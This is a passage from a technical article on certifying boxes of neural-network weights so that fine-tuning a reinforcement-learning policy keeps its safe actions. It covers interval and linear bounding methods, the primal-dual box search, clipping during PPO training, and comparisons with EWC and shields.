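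These factors multiply across layers. Sosnin and colleagues note that interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, measured the effect in random ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer. The inputs, weights and biases had random ranges within [−1, 1], and Meyer bounded the outputs using limits on the network's derivatives. The computed output range had an average width of 21 with one layer, 201 with two, 2,144 with three and about 2.9 million with six. Loose bounds explain only part of this growth, because weight ranges this wide also allow large real changes in the output.

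Looseness also affects which weights can move. Uncertainty in an early weight passes through every later layer, and the calculated radius grows at each one, whereas uncertainty in an output weight affects a logit directly. An early weight can therefore use up much more of the allowed action's lead than a late one, even if its real effect on the policy is no larger. An optimiser searching for a large box does better by giving early weights narrow ranges and later ones wide ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep enough networks, the early layers can become effectively "frozen".

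Fine-tuning must then rely mostly on the last layers. That may be enough if the downstream task can reuse what the network already computes about each state, but not if the early layers must detect something new. A developer could also deliberately freeze everything except the output layer. IBP is then exact, because the hidden values in each state are constant and each action has its own output weights. In the two-action example with only the output weights free to move, the logit limits are 2 − 3r and 1 + 3r, so the computed and true limits on r are both 1/6.

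### Tighter bounds from straight lines

Finding the exact worst case is impractical in general. Even with fixed weights and a varying input, verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Tighter methods also approximate, but they track more of how the values in a network depend on one another.

CROWN, a widely used method for bounding a network's outputs when its inputs vary, encloses each activation function between two straight lines. It can then bound an output by linear functions of the values in earlier layers and trace those bounds back to the input. Terms from the same neuron combine or cancel, which IBP does not allow.

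CROWN is much slower than IBP. For m layers of n neurons, Sosnin and colleagues give its running time as proportional to m²n³, compared with mn² for IBP. Ignoring constants, CROWN therefore takes mn times as long, or 192 times for three layers of 64 neurons. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the running time grows with the square of the depth because CROWN must trace limits back from each layer through all the layers before it. It also proposes a faster version that goes back only a fixed number of layers.

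SafeAdapt uses IBP, and Anisimov and colleagues suggest that CROWN could replace it but would need more computation. The evidence on uncertain weights suggests that the benefit would be smaller than for uncertain inputs. Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to weights that lie in intervals. CROWN chooses between the upper and lower line for a neuron according to whether a larger value of that neuron would raise or lower the output. If the weights' ranges allow both, the extended method uses a constant limit for that neuron, which no longer depends on the values in earlier layers.

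Their extended CROWN is not always tighter than IBP. On a household electricity dataset, they used each method to bound the weights that poisoned training could reach. CROWN gave tighter bounds for deeper networks, but IBP sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments, they ran both methods and kept the tighter bound each time. SafeAdapt's policies have only two hidden layers, so replacing IBP with CROWN might gain little, but running both and keeping the tighter bound could never make the bounds worse.

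Wicker and colleagues had already tried straight-line bounds on Bayesian networks. Their method replaces the product of a weight W and a value z with linear limits known as McCormick inequalities. The lower limit follows from the fact that W − W^L and z − z^L are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out gives

Wz ≥ W^L z + W z^L − W^L z^L,

which is linear in W and z because W^L and z^L are constants.

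They tested both methods on a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and both its weights and the aircraft's situation varied. The results are guaranteed lower limits on the probability that a network drawn from the distribution gives the required advice throughout a region of situations.

| Required advice | IBP | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
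| Descend | 0.974 in 136 s | 0.980 in 723 s |
| Climb | 0.970 in 117 s | 0.987 in 628 s |

The linear bounds were slightly better but took about five times as long. Both methods reached 0.9999 in two further tests, which required the network not to give particular advice. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) covers both methods for weight intervals in more detail.

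### Keeping track of shared uncertainty

Other methods express each value in the network as a formula in the uncertain quantities, so that shared terms can cancel exactly. When only the input varies, a linear formula needs n₀ coefficients and a constant, where n₀ is the number of input entries. When the weights vary, the formula also contains products of weights from different layers, and the number of terms grows exponentially with depth.

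Meyer tested a method of this kind, called error-based symbolic interval propagation. It often beats Meyer's derivative-based method when only the inputs are uncertain, but it did worse with uncertain weights. For two layers of 20 neurons, the symbolic method took 368 seconds and gave an output range 263 wide, while the derivative-based method took 0.25 seconds and gave a range 201 wide. For three layers, the symbolic method would have needed a matrix of up to 215 gigabytes.

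The derivative-based method uses the fact that an output's minimum and maximum lie at opposite corners of the box if the output only rises or only falls as each weight increases. Where the direction is unclear, the method widens the range to allow for both. It applies this to every run of consecutive layers and keeps the tightest limits. Its running time grows with the cube of both width and depth, and a network with ten layers of 100 neurons took about 47 minutes on a laptop.

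A zonotope is a compromise between an interval and a full formula. It describes a set of points as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Two values that share a coefficient change together, so the zonotope preserves the relationship between them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that, when the weights are fixed, a layer's multiplication and addition transform a zonotope exactly, and approximation is needed only at a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative.

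Uncertain weights introduce products of coefficients, which an ordinary zonotope cannot represent. If the developer replaces each product with its largest possible size, the zonotope gives the same bound as Rump's formulas in the two-action example, a lead of at least 1 − 8r − 4r². With output weights (6, 0) and (5, 1), the zonotope still certifies r up to 0.1180, while separate intervals reach only 0.055. However, every value in the network may need a coefficient for every uncertain weight before it, and a Frozen Lake policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has more than 5,000 weights.

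Polynomial zonotopes can also keep the products. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses them to handle uncertain weights in networks built as analog circuits, where manufacturing variations change the weights. In that model, a few shared factors drive the variation, but in a fine-tuning box every weight varies independently, so there are far more factors to track.

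### Splitting the box

Branch and bound divides a problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. It can settle the earlier example, in which the allowed actions had logits w and −w. When w is between 0 and 1, the first action's lower limit is 0, which exceeds the forbidden action's −0.1. When w is between −1 and 0, the second action's lower limit is 0, which also exceeds −0.1, so the whole box is safe.

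*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as the state of the art for verifying networks with fixed weights over a region of inputs. Branch and bound is much harder to apply to a box of weights. Halving the range of each of 5,000 weights would create 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ smaller boxes. Many verifiers instead split on whether each ReLU is active. Settling this for every ReLU makes a network with fixed weights linear, which leaves an easy problem, but when the weights are uncertain, the logits still contain products of weights from different layers and the problem remains hard.

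Speed matters most when searching for a large box, because the search may calculate bounds hundreds or thousands of times. A sensible approach would be to search with IBP and run a slower method once, for the final check. A box that fails under IBP might still pass that check.

### Rounding errors

The proofs behind all these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The computer that runs the policy may add numbers in a different order from the computer that checked it.

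*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers based on intervals or zonotopes therefore do not, in general, give strict guarantees about networks as deployed. It also concludes that a fully guaranteed method would probably take a prohibitive amount of computation. For a small policy, a practical precaution is to require the allowed action's lower limit to win by a margin well above the expected rounding error, not just by any positive amount. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.001 would reduce the largest box that Rump's formulas certify by only about 0.0001 in r. The margin makes an accidental failure much less likely, but it gives a strict proof only if the developer also proves a limit on the rounding error.

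## Finding a large certified box

The source policy's weights alone form a valid region, but a useless one, because staying there means ignoring the new data. A very wide box allows plenty of learning but contains policies that fail. The developer therefore looks for the largest box that still passes.

If one region contains another, the best downstream policy in the larger region is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. This argument for size applies only to nested regions. Two boxes of different shapes usually overlap only in part, and the one with more volume can be worse for learning the downstream task.

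### Maximising the volume

No practical method can search over every possible shape of region, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple families such as boxes. SafeAdapt uses boxes centred on the source weights, and Anisimov and colleagues look for the half-widths αᵢ that

maximise Σᵢ log αᵢ, subject to G(α) ≥ δ.

Here G(α) is the worst-case surrogate, the lowest score that IBP allows in any listed state. The threshold δ is M/(1+M), as before. The SafeAdapt paper prints the worst case as a minimum over the half-widths, but it should be a minimum over the policies in the box.

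The volume of a box is the product of its widths, so the logarithm of the volume is Σᵢ log αᵢ plus a constant. Using the logarithm avoids numbers too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, such as the volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ that results when 5,000 weights each have a range of width 0.01. It also stops the search from giving any weight a range of zero, because log αᵢ goes to minus infinity as αᵢ approaches zero.

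Suppose, as a simplification, that each unit of half-width on weight i lowers the allowed action's worst-case lead by cᵢ, and that the lead can fall by at most m in total. The half-widths must then satisfy Σᵢ cᵢαᵢ ≤ m. With p weights, the largest box under this objective has cᵢαᵢ = m/p for every i, so each weight uses an equal share of the available lead. A weight that affects the lead a hundred times as much as another gets a range a hundredth as wide.

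In the toy policy from the first section, the safe action leads by w₁ + w₂ = 1.0 in the source state. If the developer requires a lead of at least 0.2 throughout the box, α₁ + α₂ can be at most 0.8. The largest box then gives each weight a half-width of 0.4, as in the earlier example.

Centring the box on the source weights can exclude some safe weights. In the toy policy, raising w₁ or w₂ only makes the source state safer, so neither weight needs an upper limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow each weight separate lower and upper limits, so the box can extend further in the safe direction. How much larger this makes the box is harder to predict in a real network, because increasing a weight may make one state safer and another less safe.

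### The primal–dual search

The search turns the constrained problem into one that gradient steps can handle. It introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which sets how heavily a violation of the constraint counts, and forms the Lagrangian

L(α, λ) = Σᵢ log αᵢ + λ(G(α) − δ).

The aim is to maximise over α the minimum of L over λ. If a box satisfies the constraint, the second term is at least zero, so the minimum is at λ = 0, where L equals the log-volume. If a box violates the constraint, increasing λ makes L arbitrarily negative. The maximising α must therefore give a box that satisfies the constraint.

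Since L is to be minimised over λ and maximised over α, λ moves against its gradient and α moves along its gradient:

λ ← max(0, λ − η_d (G(α) − δ))

αᵢ ← αᵢ + η_p (1/αᵢ + λ ∂G/∂αᵢ)

Here η_d and η_p are step sizes. While the box passes, λ falls or stays at zero, and the term 1/αᵢ widens every range. When the box fails, λ rises. Widening a range cannot improve the worst case, so ∂G/∂αᵢ is zero or negative, and a large enough λ shrinks the ranges whose widening lowers the worst case most.

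*Provably Safe Model Updates* prints both updates with their signs reversed. Its Lagrangian adds λ(δ − error) to the size of the region, and the text correctly describes maximising over α and minimising over λ, but the formulas subtract the gradient for α and add it for λ. Followed literally, they would raise λ while the box passes and push the box towards a smaller size. The printed signs would be right for the negative of that Lagrangian, which is the form used for minimisation. The experiments used an existing optimisation library, Cooper, so the mistake probably affects only the printed formulas.

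The toy policy illustrates the updates, with the safe action's worst-case lead, 1 − α₁ − α₂, in place of G and a threshold of 0.2. Both half-widths start at 0.1 with a step size of 0.01, and λ starts at 0 with a step size of 1.

| Iteration | Each half-width | λ | Worst-case lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 7 | 0.410 | 0 | 0.181 |
| 17 | 0.540 | 1.80 | −0.080 |
| 29 | 0.397 | 3.94 | 0.205 |
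| 38 | 0.328 | 3.13 | 0.345 |
| Eventual values | 0.400 | 2.50 | 0.200 |

The box grows past its limit by iteration 7, but λ is still zero and increases only gradually. By iteration 17 the box contains policies that take the unsafe action. The larger λ then shrinks the box too far, and the half-widths oscillate by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle at 0.4.

In a real network, the search may find a box that is only locally optimal, because the worst case depends on the half-widths in a complicated way.

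### Re-checking every saved box

Stopping the toy search at iteration 17 would give an invalid box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a real search may also end with a box that breaks the constraint, because each step uses only a random batch of examples. A separate check after the search must therefore certify the box. For a policy, this check applies the exact test to the worst-case logits in every listed state.

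The guarantee depends entirely on this final check. If the check is correct, a badly chosen step size, a poor surrogate or a wrong sign in the updates can produce a small box or no valid box, but not a false certificate. The check would accept the toy box at iteration 7 because its worst-case lead of 0.181 is positive, even though it is below the search's threshold of 0.2.

If a box fails narrowly, the developer can shrink it by multiplying all its half-widths by the same factor below 1. Trying a few factors can be enough to find one at which the box passes. This works whenever the source policy itself passes the exact test, although the factor may be tiny.

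SafeAdapt saves boxes during the search and keeps the last one whose exact safety rate is 1.0. The search appears to run for 5,000 iterations in Frozen Lake and 20,000 in Poisoned Apple, a second grid world where the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. Each hidden layer of the policy has 64 neurons in Frozen Lake and 256 in Poisoned Apple. The box limits only the policy network. The network that PPO uses to estimate returns can change freely because it does not choose actions.

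### Why the largest box may not be the most useful

Keeping the last valid box may be a poor choice. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot an example search in which the region was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the second task appeared early. They suggest that, over time, the search favours weights that contribute little to the network's output and leaves very small ranges for weights that are decisive for the next task.

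This happens because the objective is the log-volume, and doubling any half-width adds log 2 to it, whether or not the weight is useful. The search can therefore gain volume most easily by widening the intervals for weights that barely affect the source task, and it can widen them further by narrowing the intervals for weights that do affect it.

For example, suppose one of 100 weights is sensitive and lowers the worst-case lead by 1 per unit of half-width, while each of the other 99 lowers it by 0.01 per unit. The lead can fall by 1 in total. The table compares a box with equal half-widths and the box with the largest volume.

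| Box | Sensitive weight's half-width | Other half-widths | Σ log αᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal half-widths | 0.50 | 0.50 | −68.8 |
| Largest volume | 0.01 | 1.00 | −4.6 |

The second box has about 10²⁸ times the volume of the first, but only the first lets the sensitive weight move by 0.3, as the downstream task might require. A search that starts with equal half-widths will pass close to the first box before reaching the second, because λ starts at zero and the gradient 1/αᵢ is initially the same for every weight. This fits the finding that useful boxes appear early.

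The problem is probably common, because weights that strongly affect the source task often strongly affect the downstream task too. For instance, a network that has learned to detect an agent's position will use the same weights in any task where position matters.

### Weights that the source task never uses

In the extreme case, a weight has no effect in any listed state. For example, if one of the network's inputs is zero in every source state, the first-layer weights on that input contribute zero whatever their values. IBP is exact in the first layer, so it also computes their contribution as zero, and the constraint places no limit on these weights.

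The maximisation problem then has no solution, because widening the interval for such a weight always increases the volume. For example, with the updates above, the half-width of w₃ in the toy policy grows by η_p/α at each step, so it increases without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of iterations. Even a few free weights keep the volume growing forever. A practical remedy is to cap the half-widths, or to leave free weights out of the objective and let fine-tuning change them without restriction.

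Free weights are especially important when the state includes a task flag, such as the task marker in Frozen Lake. If the flag is 0 in the source task and 1 in the downstream task, the weights from it to the first hidden layer are free. If that layer has 64 neurons, fine-tuning can set 64 weights to any value without affecting the source task. Each weight acts as an extra bias for its neuron in the downstream task only.

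Besides shifting the logits slightly, these weights can switch on extra neurons in the downstream task. Suppose a ReLU neuron is inactive in every listed source state for every policy in the box. Its output in those states is always zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the policy's behaviour there. A large positive weight from the task flag can activate the neuron in the downstream task, where its outgoing weights then take effect. With enough such neurons, the downstream task effectively has its own small network inside the larger one.

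If the task flag is 1 in the source task and 0 downstream, its weights affect only the source task, so the box limits them even though they cannot help downstream learning. Using two inputs, one for each task, avoids this because the downstream input is always zero in the source task, so its weights can change without affecting source-task behaviour.

SafeAdapt's demonstration set also creates free weights, because it lists only safety-critical states. The network has one position input per square. Only four squares of the earlier three-by-three grid are listed, so the inputs for the other five are zero in every listed state, and fine-tuning can change the weights on those inputs freely. This helps downstream learning, but it also lets the policy change its behaviour on the source task's four corner squares, which could stop it from reaching the goal. The stronger, same-action requirement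 would limit the weights for those squares.

A good downstream result with a task flag is therefore weak evidence that the method would work without one. Poisoned Apple has no flag, which is why Anisimov and colleagues describe it as the harder setting. The flag must also be correct during deployment. If the agent is in the source task but the flag indicates the downstream task, the policy receives an input outside the demonstration set, and the certificate does not apply.

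### Saving several boxes

The simplest way to avoid a large but useless box is to keep several. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save the current box at regular intervals, stop the search before it converges, and certify each saved box separately. For Split-MNIST, a benchmark that divides images of handwritten digits into a sequence of tasks with two digits each, they ran 200 iterations and saved a box every 20. Downstream training can then help the developer choose among the boxes.

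Every box contains the source weights, but the developer cannot combine limits from different boxes. All of a policy's weights must lie within the same box. In the toy policy, half-widths of 0.7 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂ guarantee a lead of 0.2, and so do half-widths of 0.1 for w₁ and 0.7 for w₂. The first box allows w₁ = −0.1 and the second allows w₂ = −0.3. A policy with both values lies in neither box, and its lead is −0.4, so it takes the unsafe action.

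Having both boxes is still better than having one. The downstream task in the toy example benefits from a lower w₁, so the first box is more useful for it, but another task might need a lower w₂. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest computing boxes that favour different directions for different kinds of future task, but they leave testing this to later work.

A developer can also compute a new box around the current weights when fine-tuning gets stuck. If accuracy on a new task misses a target, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 stored examples from each earlier task and search again from the current weights. For a policy, the demonstration set could replace the stored examples, and the new box would certify the same source behaviour as the old one. There will often be room for a new box because the old limits were calculated as if every weight were at its worst value at once, which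 is rarely true of the current policy.

### Freezing weights and using future data

Another approach is to change which weights the search widens. Freezing a weight gives it a half-width of zero, so it uses none of the available lead and the other weights can have wider ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also describe a softer version, which subtracts a penalty for wide ranges on important weights from the objective.

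The experiments use two measures of a weight's importance. Fisher information, which EWC also uses, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to a label. Synaptic intelligence adds up how much each weight's movement reduced the loss during training.

If the developer has data only from the source task, the obvious choice is to freeze the weights that matter most to that task, but this assumes that the next task does not need them. With a small sample of data from the next task, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a lookahead buffer, the developer can instead measure which weights matter least to the next task and freeze those. In the 100-weight example, freezing 82 of the insensitive weights leaves 18 weights to share the available lead, which raises the sensitive weight's half-width in the largest box from 0.01 to 0.056.

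Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested both approaches on two successive Split-MNIST tasks. The network had to distinguish all the digits without a label showing which task each image came from. It had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Without freezing, accuracy on the second task was 0.20. The table gives averages over 15 runs for selected settings.

| Data used to measure importance | Weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
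|---|---|---|---|
| Next task | 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Next task | 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Next task | 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Next task | 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Next task | 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| First task | 5% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| First task | 15% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| First task | 30% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| First task | 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With future data, freezing 82.5% of the weights raised accuracy to 0.73, while the best result without future data was about 0.39. The choice between the two importance measures hardly mattered. Freezing 95% of the weights left too few trainable weights to learn the second task, even with future data.

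The results varied widely between runs. At the best setting with future data, the standard deviation was 0.18 for synaptic intelligence and 0.15 for Fisher information, and without future data it was about 0.25. The advantage of future data is much too large to be due to chance over 15 runs, but the best proportion to freeze is uncertain, because freezing 80% or 85% gave between 0.64 and 0.67, which is within the noise of the best result. The best proportion probably depends on the network and the tasks. A developer who picks it using second-task accuracy needs enough future data to measure that accuracy.

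Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they trained classifiers on text representations from large language models. Freezing did at least as well as the plain search in every setting they tried with future data, but made little difference without future data.

The developer could collect future data by running the source policy in the downstream environment for a few episodes. But a policy that has not yet learned the downstream task may not reach its later stages, so these episodes could mislead the developer about which weights matter. A misleading sample would make the box less useful but could not make the certificate false, because the final check uses only the source-task requirement.

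The developer can also prepare the source network before the search begins. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues noticed that a network trained on its first two digits confidently assigned new digits to one of those two classes. Its weights would have to move a long way to predict anything else, perhaps further than the box allowed. They added a small penalty during training on the first task to push the network towards equal probabilities for all classes when its input is random noise. The noise must differ enough from the real data that the penalty doesn't interfere with learning the first task.

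### Shrinking a box until it passes

InterContiNet, described in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, instead starts with a large box and shrinks it. Each task has two phases. The first trains the centre of the box in the ordinary way. The second fixes the centre, sets every half-width to the largest value that fits inside the previous task's box, and shrinks the half-widths by gradient descent on the worst-case loss. For the first task, the developer chooses the starting half-width. Shrinking stops as soon as the worst-case accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the network's actual accuracy. If the network scores 95.3% and the fraction is 95%, the box should guarantee about 90.5%.

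The second phase doesn't reward size, so the result depends heavily on the starting half-widths. In the 100-weight example, gradient descent on the lost lead shrinks the sensitive weight's half-width a hundred times as fast as the others. If every half-width starts at 1, the box passes when the sensitive weight's half-width is about 0.02. If they start at 10, the sensitive weight's half-width reaches zero long before the box passes. Maximising Σᵢ log αᵢ keeps that half-width above zero, although it can still be very small.

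Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet is prone to this kind of collapse and is numerically unstable. Its published learning rates range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, which they attribute to loose interval bounds in larger networks. The InterContiNet paper acknowledges that the box could shrink to zero volume over long sequences of tasks or in very deep networks, but its networks were still able to learn after 20 tasks.

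InterContiNet's stopping rule also needs a separate final check. The rule estimates actual and worst-case accuracy from running averages over the last few batches, so the box may not quite meet the target on the full training set. One pass over all the training data would show whether it does.

In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) try to make the search easier by working in a smaller space. They use a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, here from a short list of numbers representing the task. They put a box around this list and use IBP to turn this box into a box of weights for the network that performs the task. When that network was given the task each image belonged to, average accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset they split into 20 tasks, was 79%, compared with 42% for InterContiNet.

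However, the guarantee is much weaker, because learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, which can move the weight boxes it generates for earlier tasks. HINT penalizes changes to the generated weights but does not prevent them, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the method is not strictly sound. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only as long as the penalty remains effective.

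Their theorem does not close this gap. It assumes that, after training on the last task, the final hypernetwork still gives good results throughout each task's box, and concludes that the results are good wherever those boxes overlap. A guarantee against forgetting would have to prove that assumption for the earlier tasks. A developer could get a valid certificate by checking the final boxes directly with IBP, but only after the training that might have caused the forgetting.

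### Computing cost

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed several methods on two Split-MNIST tasks and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Method | Total time | Time spent finding the box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 16 s | – |
| EWC | 15 s | – |
| Primal–dual search and restricted training | 43 s | 13 s |
| InterContiNet | 70 s | 52 s |

The primal–dual search took a quarter of the time that InterContiNet needed to find its box. By Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' figures, the search accounts for 13 of the 27 seconds that their method adds to plain training, although they attribute most of the extra time to it. The other 14 seconds probably come from keeping the weights inside the saved boxes after each update.

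The search needs more computation as the number of listed states and iterations grows, since each iteration bounds the logits in a batch of states and calculates gradients. Small grid worlds need little computation because the list is short and the networks have only thousands or tens of thousands of weights. The developer also needs to run the search only once per source policy if the same boxes serve several downstream tasks. But if the developer measures importance on data from a particular downstream task, each new task needs its own search.

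## Fine-tuning inside the box, and how other safeguards differ

Once the developer has a certified box, fine-tuning needs only one extra operation. The training algorithm takes its usual step and proposes new weights θ̂. The code then clips each weight of the policy network to its limits:

θᵢ ← min(max(θ̂ᵢ, Lᵢ), Uᵢ)

Here Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper limits on weight i. Clipping leaves a proposed value unchanged if it is between the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. The result is the point in the box closest to θ̂, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per weight and clipping makes each term as small as possible.

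In the one listed state of the earlier two-action network, the hidden values are 2 and 1, the logits are 2 for action A and 1 for action B, and only A is allowed. IBP certifies a box in which every weight can move by up to 0.11. Suppose a fine-tuning step raises B's weight on the first hidden value from 0 to 0.6. B's logit becomes 0.6×2 + 1 = 2.2, which is higher than A's, so the policy would switch to B. Clipping lowers the weight to 0.11, which makes B's logit 1.22, so the policy still takes A.

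This clipping is separate from PPO's own limit on policy changes within a batch, and the developer needs both. In the Frozen Lake experiments, PPO collects 2,048 steps of experience and goes through them ten times in groups of 64, which makes 320 gradient steps per batch. SafeAdapt clips the weights after each gradient step. With a single box, each clip takes two comparisons per weight.

A developer could also fine-tune freely and clip the weights to the box once at the end. The final policy would be just as safe, but the intermediate ones would have no guarantee. The final policy might also do badly on the downstream task, because training adjusts the weights to work together and clipping at the end moves only some of them.

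### Why the training algorithm does not matter

The certificate covers every weight vector in the box, and clipping puts the weights in the box after every update. Anisimov and colleagues therefore conclude that the greedy policy passes the exact test in every listed state at every iteration. The proof doesn't depend on the reward, the data, the learning rate or the algorithm, so the greedy policy would not step into one of the source task's holes from a listed state even if fine-tuning rewarded it for doing so.

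Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues build this independence into their definition of a safe update method, which must meet the requirement for every possible new dataset. They suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune a published model within certified limits. An auditor could then compare the resulting weights with the limits to confirm that the certificate covers them, without seeing the customer's data or code. A customer who wanted to remove the protected behaviour could still do so by skipping the clipping.

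The limits must cover everything that can change the policy network's output. For example, many reinforcement-learning programs rescale each input using a running average of past inputs. If that average keeps changing during fine-tuning, the network's response to a source-task state can change even if every weight stays within its limits. The developer should freeze the average before computing the box. The code should also reject invalid numbers, because common clipping functions leave a "not a number" value unchanged.

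PPO's second network, the critic, needs no limits on its weights. It affects the direction of each policy update, but clipping then returns the policy's weights to the box, so a bad critic can slow learning without breaking the guarantee. If the two networks shared layers, the shared weights would need limits too.

### Weights at their limits

A weight at its limit is still safe, because the certified box includes its edges. The weight can move back inside when the gradient points inwards, and the other weights continue to train. Training settles when each weight either has zero gradient or is at a limit where the gradient points outwards.

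Optimisers with momentum can delay a weight's return from its limit. Adam, for example, steps along a running average of recent gradients and typically keeps 90% of the old average at each step. If the gradient has pushed a weight against its limit for a long time and then reverses with equal strength, the average takes seven steps to change sign, and the weight stays at the limit until then.

The weights at their limits also show where the box restricts learning. The gradient on such a weight estimates how much the downstream objective would improve per unit of extra range. A developer could use these gradients to decide which ranges to widen in a new search.

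### When the best policy is outside the box

The box can exclude every policy that does both tasks, as the toy policy with three weights shows. The safe action leads by w₁ + w₂ in the source state, and the rewarded action leads by w₃ − w₁ in the downstream state. If the developer freezes w₃ at 0, the rewarded action wins only if w₁ is negative. The box with half-widths of 0.4 keeps w₁ at 0.2 or above, so no policy in it can do the downstream task. A policy outside the box with w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = 0.4 does both tasks, because the safe action leads by 0.3 and the rewarded action by 0.1.

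Anisimov and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee the box contains a policy that reaches the goal in either task. The source policy is in the box and normally reaches its own goal, but a policy fine-tuned within the box may no longer reach it, because SafeAdapt's requirement covers only unsafe actions.

No certified box can help if the same input can occur in both tasks but requires a different action in each, because keeping the source behaviour then rules out the downstream behaviour. The task marker in Frozen Lake prevents this conflict by making the inputs different.

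PPO can fail even without the box, so a poor downstream result does not by itself show that the box is the cause. If a simulator is available, the developer can run unrestricted fine-tuning for comparison. If that run succeeds, and many weights in the restricted run are at the limits of the box, the box is the likely cause.

### Using several boxes

If the developer has saved several boxes, each update needs a rule for choosing one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe two rules, both of which clip the proposed weights to each box separately. The first keeps the result closest to the proposed weights, and the second keeps the result with the lowest loss on the current batch of data.

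In the toy policy, one box had half-widths of 0.7 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂, and another had 0.1 and 0.7. If an update would set w₁ to −0.05 and w₂ to 0.4, the first box leaves those values unchanged, while the second raises w₁ to 0.5. The nearest-box rule therefore selects the first box, which also allows the downstream solution at w₁ = −0.1.

The choice of box can change from step to step without affecting safety, because each policy only has to lie in one certified box. The lowest-loss rule needs an extra forward pass for each box. It may also suit PPO less well than supervised learning, because clipping to a distant box can change the policy a lot in one step, and PPO's loss is reliable only for policies close to the one that collected the data.

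### A sequence of tasks

After the second task, the developer may want to protect both tasks while training on a third. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a new box for the second task around the current weights and intersect it with the first. The intersection is also a box, with the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each weight. Every policy in it meets both requirements.

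The intersection always contains the current weights, because clipping kept them in the first box and the second box was built around them. But it may leave them little room to change. Suppose the first box allows a weight to range from 0.2 to 1.0, and training on the second task pushes the weight down to 0.2. If the second box allows −0.1 to 0.5, the weight can now range only from 0.2 to 0.5, so it can't move any further in the direction training was pushing it.

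Each intersection can narrow a range but never widen it. If every new task halved the ranges, ten tasks would leave about a thousandth of the original width. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' algorithm stops if the intersection is empty, but the ranges would probably become too narrow for useful fine-tuning long before that.

### Recomputing the box

A developer who has kept the earlier tasks' data can recompute the box around the current weights instead of repeatedly intersecting boxes. The toy policy, with w₃ still frozen at 0, shows how much this can help. Suppose each new box must guarantee a source lead of at least 0.2, and fine-tuning lowers w₁ as far as it can while leaving w₂ at 0.4.

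| Box | Starting w₁ | Source lead at start | Half-widths of w₁ and w₂ | Lowest w₁ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Third | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Fourth | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The third box contains a policy that does both tasks, which the first box excluded. With more boxes, w₁ approaches −0.2, where the source lead is exactly 0.2.

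The source behaviour stays protected throughout, because the developer certifies each box before the weights move into it. However, each box needs another search, and the developer no longer knows the whole permitted region before fine-tuning begins. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allowed one to seven new searches per task in their image experiments, depending on how hard the setting was.

### What other safeguards restrict

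Other methods restrict different things, and so they prove different things.

| Safeguard | What it restricts | What can be proved | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified box | The weights | The greedy action is allowed in every listed state | A list of states and their allowed actions |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Nothing outright, but it penalises weight changes | Nothing about behaviour | Source-task data |
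| Probability-ratio limit | How much likelier each action can become | A limit on the chance of failure in an episode | A source policy that rarely fails, and short episodes |
| Shield | The actions the agent carries out | Often a limit on the chance or rate of violations | A check at run time, usually based on a model of the environment |

### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give it as

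L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the weight after the earlier task, Fᵢ is its Fisher information and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with a stiffer spring for weights that mattered more.

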